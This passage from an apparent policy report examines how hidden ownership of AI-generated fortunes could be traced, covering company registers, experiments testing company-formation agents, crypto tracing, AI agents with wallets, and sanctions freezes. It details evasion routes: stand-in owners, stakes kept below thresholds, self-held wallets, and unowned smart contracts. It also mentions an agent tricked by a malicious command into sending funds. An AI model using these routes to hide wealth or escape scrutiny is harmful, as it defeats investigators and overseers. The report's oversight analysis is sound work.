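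The UK also has a rule for cases like the five colleagues with 20% each. If shareholders have agreed in advance to vote together, each counts as holding all their combined shares, even if the agreement is unwritten or not legally binding. A UK company run this way would have to report all five colleagues, but the registrar would rarely learn of the agreement unless one of them disclosed it.

### The Global Shell Games experiment

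These tests matter only if somebody establishes who the owners are. International standards leave much of that work to company-formation agents, the firms that set up and sell companies. In 2010 and 2011 Findley and colleagues tested whether agents did this work. They searched online for agents in every country and found 3,773, of which 1,785 were in the United States. They sent 7,466 emails to agents in 182 countries under the names of 21 invented consultants. Each consultant claimed to want a company to limit liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential, and asked about the price and the identity documents required. The researchers did not buy any companies.

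They assigned different versions of the email at random. In the control version, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the consultant worked in government procurement and came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. In the terrorism version, the consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the rules of FATF, the international standard-setter, mentioned penalties for breaking those rules, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

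A reply counted as fully compliant only if the agent asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document. Asking for an uncertified copy counted as partial compliance.

| Version of the email | International sample: no identification required | International sample: certified identification required | US sample: no identification required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% |
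| Corruption | 8.9% | 15.2% | 10.1% |
| Terrorism | 5.4% | 15.3% | 5.7% |
| FATF rules mentioned | 9.0% | 16.9% | 9.8% |
| Penalties mentioned (the US version named the tax authority) | 7.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% |
| Extra payment offered | 6.0% | 14.2% | Not tested |

These are shares of all emails, more than half of which got no answer. Among the replies, 22% required no identification, about a quarter asked for something weaker than a certified copy, and only about a quarter asked for proper identification. The rest refused the business.

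Obvious warning signs made little difference. The terrorism version made it harder to get an anonymous company, but the corruption version did not. Findley and colleagues were worried that agents asked the corrupt-looking customers for certified documents less often, but most of that fall came from agents who did not answer. Among agents who answered, 34% asked the control customers for certified documents and 33% asked the corrupt-looking ones. Offering extra money had a clearer effect, reducing that share to 28%. Mentioning the rules had no measurable benefit. The threat of the US tax authority did work on American agents, which suggests they feared a domestic enforcer more than a distant standard-setter.

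The researchers were most surprised by the results by country, which they expressed as the average number of agents a customer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. The figure was 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and only 8 in rich OECD countries. No agent approached in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered a company without asking for identification. Britain, Australia and Canada ranked near the bottom, and American incorporation services ranked above only Kenya's. Those in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the least careful in the United States. Of the 1,722 agents in the separate US sample, ten asked for certified documents.

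Regulation is the most likely explanation. Foreign pressure had led many offshore centres to license and inspect their agents, while the United States did neither. *Anonymous shell companies*, a related paper by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that firms in OECD countries complied significantly less than those in tax havens, but it comes from the same research programme, so it is not independent confirmation.

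The agents who didn't reply were probably not refusing the request. When the researchers sent them a harmless note asking only whether they were still in business, more than 90% ignored that too. One weakness of the study is that it measured offers, not completed sales. Some agents may have asked for a passport once an order arrived, so the true rate of anonymous companies could be lower.

### A repeat, and a test of banks

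The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 5,400 emails about companies. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of agents who required no identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals also rose, from 10.5% to 14.5%, which may mean that some agents had become more careful. The two groups of agents differed, and the researchers put little weight on such small changes, but a decade of new rules had produced no visible improvement.

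The same paper compares the first round with a database of countries' laws. Agents complied more where the law was stricter, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries, so a country's statutes are a poor guide to what its agents do.

A shell company is of limited use without a bank account, so Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) also tested banks. For *Banking bad*, they formed real shell companies, some with signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion and others that looked harmless, and used them to ask internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. The banks paid very little attention to the difference in risk. A summary of the version that Findley and colleagues published in 2025 is slightly more favorable to the banks, reporting that they responded slightly to the customer's country and little to the prospect of more revenue.

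None of the invented customers resembled an AI trading firm with American owners, which would probably arouse even less suspicion.

### The UK's public register

Since 2016 anyone has been able to look up a UK company's "people with significant control", meaning those with more than 25% of the shares or votes, the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or some other significant influence. The register normally hides only their home address and day of birth. For years the registrar, Companies House, accepted entries without verifying them. Findley, Gullo and colleagues mention entries that named the owner as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and as Mr XXXXXX.

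Companies House began requiring identity checks on 18 November 2025. New directors must verify their identity before appointment, and new owners within 14 days. Existing directors and owners had deadlines spread over the following year. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90% of live companies had complied by the first anniversary. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, gives a more exact figure of 88.1% for 11 November, with another 11.4% on the way to compliance or enforcement. The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. The Insolvency Service (2026) announced its first prosecutions in September.

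The new checks should remove invented people from the register, which helps investigators because a verified name belongs to someone they can question. But the checks do not establish that this person owns the company, so a willing stand-in could pass them. They also do not yet apply to companies listed on the register as owners.

Owners are harder to trace through trusts. According to a letter from the UK government (2026), if a trustee holds a company's shares, the company reports the trustee, and reports a beneficiary only if that person has significant influence or control over the trust. The tax authority keeps a separate register of trusts and their beneficiaries, but outsiders must apply to see it.

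### The EU after the 2022 ruling

A 2018 law required EU countries to open their company ownership registers to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement because it let an unlimited number of people learn about an owner's finances. At least eight countries closed their registers to the public almost immediately, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). Fourteen countries formally kept theirs open, though often with fees or identification requirements.

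The court was just as strict on 3 September 2026, when it ruled in a Latvian case that countries may not put the personal details of all shareholders in public limited companies online without conditions (Court of Justice of the European Union, *EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all*, 2026).

The replacement is access for people with a "legitimate interest". Journalists, campaign groups and academics who work on money laundering are presumed to qualify, as are people who may do business with the company. One country's approval should be valid in the others. Tax authorities, police and banks have their own access. The detailed rules were due by 10 July 2026, but in September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 countries that had not declared full compliance. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) found that only Austria had moved from a new law to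 working access two months later. The common definition of a beneficial owner and most of the remaining rules take effect on 10 July 2027.

Public access has produced some results. In 2018, Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's open register to identify the Czech prime minister as the beneficiary of a large agricultural company. Luxembourg removed more companies from its books than it added in 2020, the year after its register opened. Transparency International EU links the two, but the pandemic also began that year, so the timing alone proves little. The new rules might help an academic who studies AI and power less than they help a reporter on corruption, because the presumption depends on a connection with money laundering or related crimes.

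### Offshore registers

Agents in the offshore centres did best in the experiment, but it is very hard for outsiders to find out what those agents know. Gibraltar, Montserrat and St Helena have public registers, but their company-formation industries are small. The BVI, the Cayman Islands and Bermuda, which depend much more on company formation, open their registers only to applicants with a legitimate interest.

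Transparency International UK tried these systems or studied their rules in 2026. Applicants must ask about one company at a time and cannot search by a person's name. In Cayman, journalists waited months for an answer. The BVI planned to charge $75 per request and to notify the owner, who could object on limited grounds. Some of the data was poor, with entries that named another company or even a liquidator as the beneficial owner, and one that conflicted with the UK's own records. *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy II* (2026), a review the group published in November, found that Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man had not yet opened any such access.

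Police don't have to use this route. *Overseas Territories*, an older UK government note, says the territories with financial centres already share ownership data with British law enforcement in real time. Yet on 30 November 2026 a minister was still pressing for direct access to the non-public registers, according to UK Parliament's *British Virgin Islands* (2026). American investigators normally have to send a request.

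| Register | Who can look | Can they start from a person's name? |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Anyone | Yes |
| EU under the new rules | Authorities, banks and approved applicants | Yes, for journalists and campaign groups |
| BVI and Cayman Islands | Authorities, and applicants case by case | Not applicants |
| Jersey, Guernsey, Isle of Man | Authorities and regulated firms | Not outsiders, who have no access yet |
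| US federal register | Mainly authorities | Only for foreign owners of foreign companies |

### The separate tax trail

Tax authorities exchange information independently of these registers. Under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard, banks in more than 100 jurisdictions determine where their account holders are tax residents and, for many holding companies, who controls them. Once a year the banks report balances and income to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the owner's home country. The United States has not joined. It relies on the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010, under which foreign banks report accounts held by Americans, and it sends other countries less information than it receives. If the five colleagues' company opened an account in London, the IRS would probably learn of it the following year. An account in New York would produce no such report, though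 the company's tax return would still name the five.

### What foreign registers would show about a US group

If the five colleagues used a US company, a US bank and US suppliers, no foreign law would require them to report their ownership, so foreign registers would reveal nothing about them.

That would change if they expanded abroad, as a group that needs data centres might well do. Bloomberg Law's *What UK's PSC Regime Means for U.S. Fund Managers, Entrepreneurs* explains that the UK rules apply to parents formed anywhere, so a UK subsidiary would have to identify anyone with a majority stake in its American parent. If the parent had five equal owners, there would be nobody to report unless they had agreed to vote together or one of them dominated the rest. The subsidiary would still need a director with a verified identity. An American company that bought land in the UK would have to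 join a separate register of overseas entities. *Schedule 2 Registrable beneficial owners* (2022) applies the same majority test to indirect ownership for that register. A single owner with 60% would appear on both registers under their own name.

An AI company worried about one of its researchers would also find the UK register the easiest to search. Staff could search for the researcher's name among British directors in a few minutes, for free. But the company would learn very little from finding no match, because a researcher in California has no particular reason to form a company in Britain.

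The chain is hardest to follow when it leads from abroad into the United States. When a foreign investigator traces a data centre to an LLC in Wyoming or Delaware, the federal ownership register now has no entry for the LLC's owners, and the agent that formed it may never have asked for a passport.

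## Cryptocurrency and accounts operated by AI agents

A group can hold cryptocurrency without a company or a bank account, and so without passing any of the checks described so far. It usually has to prove its identity only when it exchanges the cryptocurrency for ordinary money. AI agents can now also make payments themselves, and it is unclear whom a firm should identify when software runs the account.

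### Where the identity checks are

Cryptocurrency is digital money that people transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger with identical copies on many computers. The ledger shows how much each address holds. Whoever has an address's private key, in effect a very long password, can spend the money there. Anyone can create an address in seconds with free software that does not require a name.

Most cryptocurrency users have their identity checked because they use an exchange, a firm that swaps cryptocurrency for dollars and often keeps its customers' keys. US law treats exchanges as money services businesses, so they must identify their customers and file suspicious activity reports. The CDD Rule does not cover money services businesses, so it does not require an exchange to ask who owns a company that is its customer, though many exchanges ask anyway.

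The owner of a self-held wallet keeps the keys, so there is no firm to check the owner's passport or answer an investigator's subpoena. Stablecoins are a partial exception. These are cryptocurrencies that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and some issuers can freeze the coins at a particular address even when the holder has the keys. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, note that stablecoins are still popular with money launderers, which suggests that these controls have limits.

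| Where the money is | Who has checked the owner's name | Who can stop a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Account at an exchange | The exchange | The exchange |
| Stablecoins in a self-held wallet | Usually nobody | The issuer, if it has built in a freeze |
| Bitcoin in a self-held wallet | Nobody | Nobody |

### How tracing works

Investigators can read every transfer on most blockchains without a court order, which they cannot do with bank accounts. But the ledger records addresses and amounts, not names, so most of the work is connecting addresses to people.

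Investigators need an address to start from, such as one that a theft victim has reported. They follow the money from one address to the next and group together addresses that probably have the same owner. For example, if a single Bitcoin payment draws on six addresses, the payer probably holds the keys to all six. When some of the money reaches an exchange, investigators can demand the customer's name, identity documents and linked bank account. They can then link that customer to years of earlier payments, because nobody can delete payments from the ledger.

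The method can fail in several ways. The grouping is an inference and may be wrong, and some blockchains hide addresses and amounts. An exchange in a poorly regulated country may know little about its customers. Mixing also obscures where money came from by blending different people's transactions, as the news site Blockworks explains.

Finding the first address may be the hardest part of tracing hidden AI wealth, because nobody complains about a fortune that a group has earned lawfully, and its address looks like millions of others. But if the group traded on a blockchain, anyone could see its profits, so an analyst who searched for improbably successful traders might find the address without knowing whose it was.

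Investigators could then learn the name from the group's spending. Suppose the group wants to buy $50 million worth of servers. Most suppliers want dollars, so it would have to sell its cryptocurrency through an exchange or a similar firm. If a supplier accepted stablecoins, the group could skip that step, but the supplier would still know who signed the contract and where it delivered the servers. Marino and Juels expect exchanges to become less necessary as stablecoins grow more popular. If they are right, investigators will depend more on suppliers, which, unlike banks, have no general duty to check customers' identities or report suspicious activity.

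### New duties for stablecoin issuers

The Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins (GENIUS) Act of 2025 brings approved issuers of payment stablecoins under anti-money-laundering rules. Regulators were still writing the details in late 2026. In April, FinCEN and OFAC proposed rules on issuers' anti-money-laundering and sanctions duties, and BDO expects the final version to take effect by 18 January 2027. In June, FinCEN and four banking regulators proposed requiring each issuer to keep a written customer-identification programme suited to its size and business, according to Willkie's *FinCEN issues joint proposed rule* (2026). A separate Treasury proposal on issuing, offering and selling stablecoins in the United States was open for comment until 19 October, according to NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*.

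These duties will probably reveal less about a hidden group than they might appear to. Large issuers sell mainly to exchanges and other big firms, and the coins then pass from one holder to another. A group that received stablecoins for its work might never be the issuer's customer, so the issuer would have no reason to ask its name. An issuer that can freeze coins could still do so if an investigator told it which address to block. The Act is therefore likely to be more useful for denying a group its money than for identifying it.

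### The proposals FinCEN withdrew

In October and November 2026, FinCEN withdrew three older proposals to collect more information about cryptocurrency payments. None had taken effect, so the withdrawals removed no existing duty.

In 2023, FinCEN proposed labelling international cryptocurrency mixing a class of transactions "of primary money laundering concern", as GRIP's *FinCEN targets international crypto mixers as money-laundering havens* reported. Under that label, US financial firms would have had to report transactions that they knew or suspected involved mixing abroad. Blockworks questioned whether this would work, since cryptocurrency has no central operator and its users do not appear under their own names. Firms also cannot report mixing that they fail to notice.

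In 2020 FinCEN proposed that banks and money services businesses verify their customers' identities and file reports when larger sums moved to or from self-held wallets. The cryptocurrency industry called the rule unfeasible, according to Ostroff, a lawyer who writes on consumer finance. Ostroff reports that the Treasury withdrew the proposal in August 2024, and a timeline by the news site CryptoSlate also ends with the Treasury listing it as withdrawn. Pape (2026), in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*, reports that FinCEN formally dropped it in October 2026 along with the mixing proposal, citing the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda.

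The third proposal, also from 2020, concerned the identifying information that financial firms must collect and pass on with a transfer. It would have lowered the threshold for payments across US borders from $3,000 to $250 and explicitly applied the rule to cryptocurrency. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* describes the plan as controversial.

The loss of the wallet proposal does the most harm to a search for AI-derived wealth. FinCEN would have received a report whenever more than $10,000 moved between a self-held wallet and a US exchange account, whether or not anyone suspected a crime. Each report would have linked a named customer to a wallet, a link that tracing usually lacks. Like the cash reports that Dennis Hastert tried to avoid, these reports would have covered lawful money too, so the privacy objection to the ownership register also applies to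 them. The cross-border proposal would have mattered much less, because a group that moves millions of dollars is far above either threshold. The mixing proposal was aimed mainly at money from crimes such as ransomware.

### When an AI agent runs the account

Identity checks make it hard for an AI agent to open an account on its own. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) reports that payment firms ask for government identity documents, a physical address and a phone number, and that some have staff review applications by hand. The firms also use tests designed to keep out automated users, and their fraud software may flag an agent that makes many payments in quick succession. Even where an agent could pass the checks, a person usually has to take part. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, who work at a company called Fewsats, regard these obstacles as a barrier to a more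 efficient economy. The barrier is useful to anyone looking for hidden owners, because at least one person has to come forward.

That person can then let an agent operate the account. Marino and Juels cite products from card companies and payment firms that let agents buy things for consumers, as well as software from the exchange Coinbase that gives agents their own cryptocurrency wallets. But *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) suggests that a bank may not let an outside agent sign transactions directly, though it might use its own agents to prepare instructions. With cryptocurrency, an agent that has a key needs nobody's permission to make a payment. Under the x402 payment standard, for example, a website quotes a price, the agent pays in stablecoins, and the website delivers the data or computing without either side opening an account.

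Marino and Juels expect three kinds of harm from agents with wallets:

- **Autonomy.** Nobody may be able to stop or reverse an agent's payments. The same is true of any smart contract it launches, which is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically.
- **Anonymity.** Investigators may be unable to connect harmful activity to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent is involved.
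- **Automaticity.** Because a smart contract guarantees payment, an agent can hire strangers who would otherwise not trust it, and they may not realise that they are working for software.

The incidents that Marino and Juels cite are mostly mishaps. One agent sent somebody tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip, and another sent about $100,000 to an attacker who had given it a malicious command. These cases show that agents already control substantial sums, but not that anyone has hidden a fortune this way. Marino and Juels acknowledge that critics might see only familiar cryptocurrency crimes with a new perpetrator, and that exchanges and stablecoin freezes limit the damage. They reply that agents can work on a much larger scale than people and may pursue goals that nobody intended.

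Anonymity is the most relevant of the three to hidden wealth, because an agent's routine trading would look like anyone else's. Automaticity could also matter, because people who took work through a smart contract could tell an investigator little about the group.

### Who is the customer?

If an AI agent controls a wallet and makes its own payments, the customer a firm must identify could be any of several parties. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, name the person or company that deployed the agent, the company that supplied the AI model, and the developer of the software that connects the two. They warn that launderers could exploit this uncertainty by passing money through chains of agents until nobody can tell who ultimately owns it.

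One proposal would divide anti-money-laundering duties between whoever deploys an AI agent and the operator of the platform on which it runs. The deployer would first pass an identity check that ties their legal identity to the agent's digital one. The platform operator would watch for suspicious payments and report them. The agent itself would have no duties, since no country licenses AI agents as financial institutions.

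This seems sensible for agents on a commercial platform, but a group with its own model would probably also run its own computers and hold its own keys. It would then be both deployer and operator, so no outsider would check its identity or report its payments. Even on a commercial platform, the deployer might be a company, or one employee acting for several owners. AI also makes identity fraud easier, so the name on file may belong to someone unconnected to the agent.

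### Know Your Agent checks

Gong proposes a fuller set of questions, called Know Your Agent by analogy with KYC. Any firm that lets an agent take financial actions would have to ask them repeatedly, because an agent's model, tools and suppliers can change after approval. The last column of the table applies each check to the five colleagues' trading company.

| Check | What the firm would record | What it could reveal about the five colleagues |
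|---|---|---|
| Identity | A lasting identifier for the agent, its operator, and the legal person behind it | The company's name, and perhaps nothing more |
| Capability | The model or software version, the agent's tools, test results and operating limits | That the company uses a model nobody else has |
| Authority | The agent's instructions, wallet permissions, spending limits and approved trading partners | Who set the limits, possibly the hired manager |
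| Provenance | The instruction, data and model version behind each action | Who gave the instruction, if the logs name people |
| Recourse | Who can pause the agent, and how others can dispute what it did | At least one person with practical control |

Gong distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do. For example, an agent may be able to trade anything, while its owner has allowed it to trade only government bonds. A firm would keep evidence that each payment stayed within the permission, including the price quoted, the limit in force and proof of delivery. The records need not be public, but auditors and regulators could use them to reconstruct what happened. Small routine payments could go through automatically, while an unusual amount or a new trading partner would need a person's approval.

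The identity check has the same weakness as many ownership records, because a "legal person" can be a shell company. The capability check is more promising, because the bank would have to ask which AI model its customer uses. If the customer truthfully named an unreleased model, a well-informed compliance officer would know where the profits came from, and possibly which AI company to contact. But the bank would be relying on the customer's own answer, which it could seldom verify.

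No law requires these checks yet, and voluntary schemes have a poor record so far. Gong cites two studies that found many entries in an existing blockchain registry for agents were placeholders with no working agent.

### Registered companies run by AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would go further and create a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. It would work roughly as follows:

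1. The owners register the A-corp and disclose who they are. A national registry stores this along with the public keys that let others check the A-corp's digital signatures.
2. A managing AI receives the master key. It can give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100.
3. Whenever an agent buys or signs something, it presents a credential. The other party checks it against the registry in a fraction of a second, and a payment above the agent's limit fails.
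4. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signed records back from the agent to the master key, the A-corp and its owners.

This would be much stricter for the five colleagues than the CDD Rule. The proposal mentions no minimum shareholding, so a truthful registration would presumably name all five. As with land, a change of owner would take effect only once the registry recorded it, so new owners could not quietly take over an existing company.

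It is less clear who would see the names. Arbel and colleagues describe a public registry that ties the actions of AI systems to known people, but they say an agent's credential need not reveal its owner to a trading partner. They compare it to a credit card, where the shop sees a valid card and only the bank knows the customer, unless a court or investigator demands the name. If anyone could search the registry by name, an AI company could look up its own researchers. Investigators would need a reason to look if only they could see the owners, which is the difficulty with bank files today.

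Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would register voluntarily, since some businesses prefer not to know who is paying them. They want the law eventually to require agents to register before acting in public, and to require businesses to check agents' credentials or share liability for the harm agents cause. A lighter version could begin with high-risk fields such as finance. They answer the objection that A-corps would help AI systems accumulate wealth by saying that the state could at least see, tax and confiscate it. That is a fair point when the alternative is a self-held wallet.

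The scheme would not apply to people who act for themselves. If the colleagues' model only recommended trades and the hired manager placed the orders, the company might not have to register. A registry would also need a way to catch owners who register under someone else's name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar register that would tie each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Unless that register also required the names of human owners, the trail could again end at a shell company.

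The technology is probably the easier part, since websites already prove their identity with much the same kind of digital certificate. The politics look harder in the United States, because lawmakers would have to require disclosures from AI-run companies that the government no longer requires from companies run by people.

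## What sanctions screening catches and what a sanctions freeze can do

Sanctions screening finds only people already on a government's list, so the five colleagues will pass the check at every bank as long as no official has heard of them. Sanctions could be more useful later, once someone has worked out who owns a fortune and the government wants to stop the owners from spending it.

### How screening works

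Anyone can download OFAC's main list, the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons. An entry gives a name and often aliases, a date of birth, an address or a passport number, and some entries include cryptocurrency addresses. US law forbids Americans and American companies from dealing with anyone on the list, and OFAC can fine a firm that does so unknowingly. The law does not strictly require firms to screen, but banks do it to protect themselves.

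A bank's software compares customers with the sanctions list when they open an account and again when the list changes. It also checks the names on payments. A Russian or Arabic name can have several English spellings, so the software scores how similar two names are instead of requiring an exact match, and raises an alert when the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more misspellings but also flags more innocent people with similar names. An analyst then compares birth dates, nationalities and addresses, and usually finds that the customer is not the listed person.

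If the match is real, the bank must block the property. It holds the money in an interest-bearing account, where nobody can withdraw it without OFAC's permission, and reports the block to OFAC within ten business days. Sanctions also forbid some payments in which no listed person has an interest, such as a payment for goods going to an ordinary company in Iran. The bank refuses these payments and reports the refusal.

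### The 50 percent rule

Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* (2014), a company that is not on the list is still blocked if listed people together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* points out that adding the stakes together reversed OFAC's earlier advice on the Russia sanctions.

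If two listed people own 30% and 25% of a company, the company is blocked because their combined stake is 55%. It is not blocked if one listed person owns 49% and nobody else on the list owns any of it. By contrast, the 25% test in the bank rule applies to each owner separately.

| Stakes held by listed people | OFAC's 50 percent rule | Whom the bank's 25% test names |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 25% | Blocked (55%) | Both |
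| 49% | Not blocked | That person |
| 25% and 25% | Blocked (50%) | Both |
| 20%, 20% and 20% | Blocked (60%) | Nobody |

The case in the last row is a problem for banks because a bank that follows the CDD Rule exactly could still break sanctions law by serving such a company. According to the National Law Review, OFAC penalised a company in 2025 over 21 apparent violations involving blocked Russian entities, partly because the company had not checked carefully enough who owned some of them.

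OFAC also tests ownership at each link in a chain of companies instead of multiplying the percentages. If a sanctioned person owns half of a parent company that owns half of a trading firm, both companies are blocked, even though that person's share of the trading firm's profits is only 25%.

The 50 percent rule is based on ownership, so a listed person could in principle control a company and stay outside the rule by owning less than half of it. OFAC has begun to close this gap with guidance on sham transactions. Davis Polk connects the guidance to a US trust that OFAC treated as blocked because a listed person could direct it, although he did not own 50% of it. The firm sees a tension between this treatment and the 50 percent rule. The change helps investigators, but banks can no longer rely on ownership percentages alone.

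### When sanctions would touch an AI fortune

The five colleagues could trade American shares for years without sanctions affecting them. Sanctions would apply if one of their investors, customers or suppliers were on a sanctions list, or if they did business with a sanctioned country.

If the company breaks sanctions by accident, it will most likely be through its customers. An AI agent that takes thousands of small jobs online may end up working for someone in Iran or North Korea, and OFAC could fine the company even if none of the five knew. Screening clients' names would not remove this risk, because some sanctions programmes block people who are on no list. OFAC gives the example of people who meet the legal definition of a blocked government. Wilful violations are crimes, and the U.S. Treasury's *EO 14294 Treasury Report* lists a maximum penalty of twenty years in prison and a $1 million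 fine under the North Korea programme.

Money from outside investors is a more serious risk for a group that needs to pay for computing quickly. A billionaire on a sanctions list may have plenty to invest and few places that will accept it, and may want secrecy as much as the group does.

### GVA Capital and its Russian investor

GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture firm, invests in artificial intelligence, robotics and self-driving vehicles. In June 2025 OFAC fined it $215,988,868 for managing an investment for Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch and legislator.

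According to OFAC (2025), GVA's managers visited Kerimov at his estate in France in 2016 and showed him prototypes made by a US company. He agreed to invest, and GVA was told to arrange the details with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev. That September, a Guernsey partnership sent $20 million to a Delaware company that GVA had set up for the investment. From 2017, a Delaware trust called Heritage Trust held Kerimov's American assets, including this investment.

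OFAC listed Kerimov in April 2018, and GVA asked for legal advice. The resulting opinion wrongly concluded that the partnership was not blocked, because no listed person nominally owned half of it. But it also warned GVA that no sale or transfer of the shares could involve Kerimov, directly or indirectly. GVA went on to deal in the investment, or try to, four times:

- In December 2018 it signed over the partnership's stake, then valued at $18.5 million, to another company under the same trust.
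- In 2019 it tried to sell the stake for $20 million, and sent the terms to the nephew before making the trustee a formal offer.
- In 2020 it tried to sell this stake and two others for $50 million.
- In 2021 it prepared to hand out shares that would have brought Kerimov at least $18.5 million.

These sums add up to $107 million. The maximum civil penalty is generally twice the value of the transaction, which accounts for $214 million of the fine. The other $1,988,868 was for GVA's response to a subpoena. It had handed over about 173 documents and certified that there were no more, then produced roughly 1,300 others two years later. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that this was OFAC's largest fine since its settlement with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2023, and that GVA has not settled or admitted wrongdoing.

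OFAC advises venture firms, lawyers and trust companies to consider who controls or influences an investment as well as whose name is on it. A firm that knows who the real investor is can't rely on paperwork that names someone else. This matters for AI finance because sanctions already apply to investment advisers, who still have no general anti-money-laundering duties. An AI company raising money could reasonably ask its venture investors whose money they manage and who makes the decisions.

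The case is weaker evidence that sanctions uncover hidden owners. GVA's managers had met Kerimov, so they did not need software to identify him. A fund that had seen only the Guernsey partnership's name would probably have found no match. OFAC learned of the holding only in April 2021, three years after it listed Kerimov, when it heard that shares were about to be transferred. By then the investment had grown to about $436 million.

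### Freezing a fortune after exposure

A listing takes legal effect immediately. OFAC does not need a judge's approval and normally gives no warning, because the target could then move the money. Every American bank, broker and supplier must stop dealing with that person. The owner keeps legal title to the frozen assets, and the government usually has to go to court to take them permanently.

In practice the freeze works only on assets that somebody can connect to the listed person. Kerimov's American property was legally blocked from 6 April 2018, but OFAC did not send Heritage Trust a blocking notice until 23 June 2022. The trust then held about $1.3 billion, and OFAC believes the notice stopped all of it from leaving the country. The notice came about fourteen months after the first tip. If an investigation of an AI group took as long, the group could spend much of its fortune before the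 freeze.

Most US sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and can then block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Officials can also block property while still investigating.

This foreign element is a serious obstacle if the owners are five Americans with an American company. US citizenship does not rule out a listing, since OFAC has listed US citizens and organisations before, usually for helping foreign terrorists or other foreign targets. But an entirely domestic plan to gain power with honestly earned money would not fit the statute. In June 2025 President Trump also narrowed the executive order on cyber sanctions to cover only foreign persons, so OFAC could not use it against Americans who hacked an exchange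 from California. Prosecutors could still ask a court to seize the stolen money.

Americans also have constitutional protection. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court held that OFAC should have obtained a warrant before freezing an Oregon charity's assets and should have told the charity more about the reasons. The court still upheld the decision to list the charity, so the ruling slows freezes on domestic targets but does not prevent them.

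The Tornado Cash case set a different limit. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mix cryptocurrency from many users. OFAC sanctioned it in August 2022, after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The court reasoned that the 1977 law allows the government to block property, but that these particular contracts are not anyone's property because nobody can own, change or switch them off. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

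Under the ruling, OFAC can still list the people who use such software and block the cryptocurrency they own. An AI group's wallets would count as property if OFAC could name the owners and had legal grounds to list them. But if the group launched an unchangeable program with no owner on a blockchain, the government probably could not use this law against the program itself.

All of this depends on the White House and the Treasury wanting to act. If a head of government belonged to the group, sanctions would be useless against it, and the leader might even try to use them against rivals.

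### Cutting a foreign network off from US banks

FinCEN can also order American financial firms to stop sending money to a foreign institution or receiving money from it, under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act or the newer section 9714(a) of the Combating Russian Money Laundering Act. Either section can apply to a whole class of transactions. Cooley's *FinCEN’s NPRM Signals an Expanded Use of Section 311* describes a proposal aimed at transactions involving ten Mexican gambling establishments. These orders do not freeze anyone's assets, but a foreign payment firm that cannot deal in dollars may lose much of its business.

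The government used both kinds of measure against A7, a payment network that the fugitive Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor and a Russian bank created in late 2024. A7 relies on companies in other countries, which it calls sub-agents. According to The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026), these companies use falsified trade papers to make payments for sanctioned parties look like ordinary commerce. MLex's *A7 Network uses ‘constellation’ of sub-agents to access financial system, US says* reports that there were hundreds of sub-agents and that no Russian or other sanctioned customer appeared in the payment chain. A bank could therefore have screened every name on a payment without finding a sanctioned party.

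On 1 October 2026 OFAC sanctioned the A7 network as a significant transnational criminal organisation. FinCEN proposed banning transfers involving the sub-agents and sent banks a list of warning signs. According to Treasury figures in Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026), the sub-agents handled more than $17 billion between January 2025 and June 2026. A7 claimed a total volume equivalent to $91.5 billion, about 13% of Russia's foreign trade in 2025, but it has reason to exaggerate because it sells its services.

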